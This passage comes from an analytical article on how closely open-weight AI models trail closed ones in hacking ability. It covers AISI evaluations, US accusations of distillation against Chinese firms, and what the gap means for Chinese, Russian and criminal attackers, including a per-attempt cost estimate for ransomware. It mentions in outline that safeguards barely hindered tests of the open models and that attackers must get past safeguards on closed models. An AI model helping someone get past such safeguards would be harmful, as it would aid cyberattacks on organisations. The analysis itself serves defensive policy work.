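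None of this applies to open models, which attackers can modify and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of either model.

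OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation of 2027. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards. The gap was also wider on the ranges than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

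Part of the dispute over this gap is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters reported that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

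If the US official is right, preventing distillation would give defenders more time. Safeguards may help less, even though a model that refuses hacking requests gives a copier few examples of hacking to learn from. The Decoder reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a company could gain much of that ability by copying ordinary coding work, which no safeguard would block.

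### What this means for each kind of attacker

Restrictions on American models probably constrain China less than Russia or cybercriminals. Chinese companies make the leading open models, and China's intelligence services may be able to get help from those companies or use their unreleased models. At worst, China would be some months behind the best American models. But the tests provide little evidence about the kind of operation for which the NCSC ranks China first, because AISI did not measure whether a model could stay hidden in a network for years. The NCSC expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, which is a more serious problem in espionage than in theft.

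Russia seems to depend more on other countries' models. In the two clearest published cases, its hackers used Anthropic's Claude and a Chinese open model. American companies can ban Russian users they identify, but nobody can take back a model that Russia has downloaded. Cooling Tower is a more relevant test than Zero Energy for sabotage like the attack on Poland's energy grid. The best model finished Cooling Tower in only three of ten attempts, but it predates both Astra models, so the result may already understate what is possible.

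Criminals have the most to gain once open models catch up. A gang with few skilled members could get help that it now has to buy or recruit, and it needs to stay hidden only until it has stolen or locked the victim's files. Cost would hardly deter it. The median successful run cost $168 with a model that criminals cannot freely use. At that price per attempt, a gang could fail almost 3,000 times before spending as much as a single $500,000 ransom. The price of an open model would differ, but AISI found the Chinese models much cheaper to run than the closed ones it compared them with. Until open models catch up, criminals must get past the safeguards on American models or use weaker ones, which are already good enough against organisations that leave old passwords and unprotected systems exposed.
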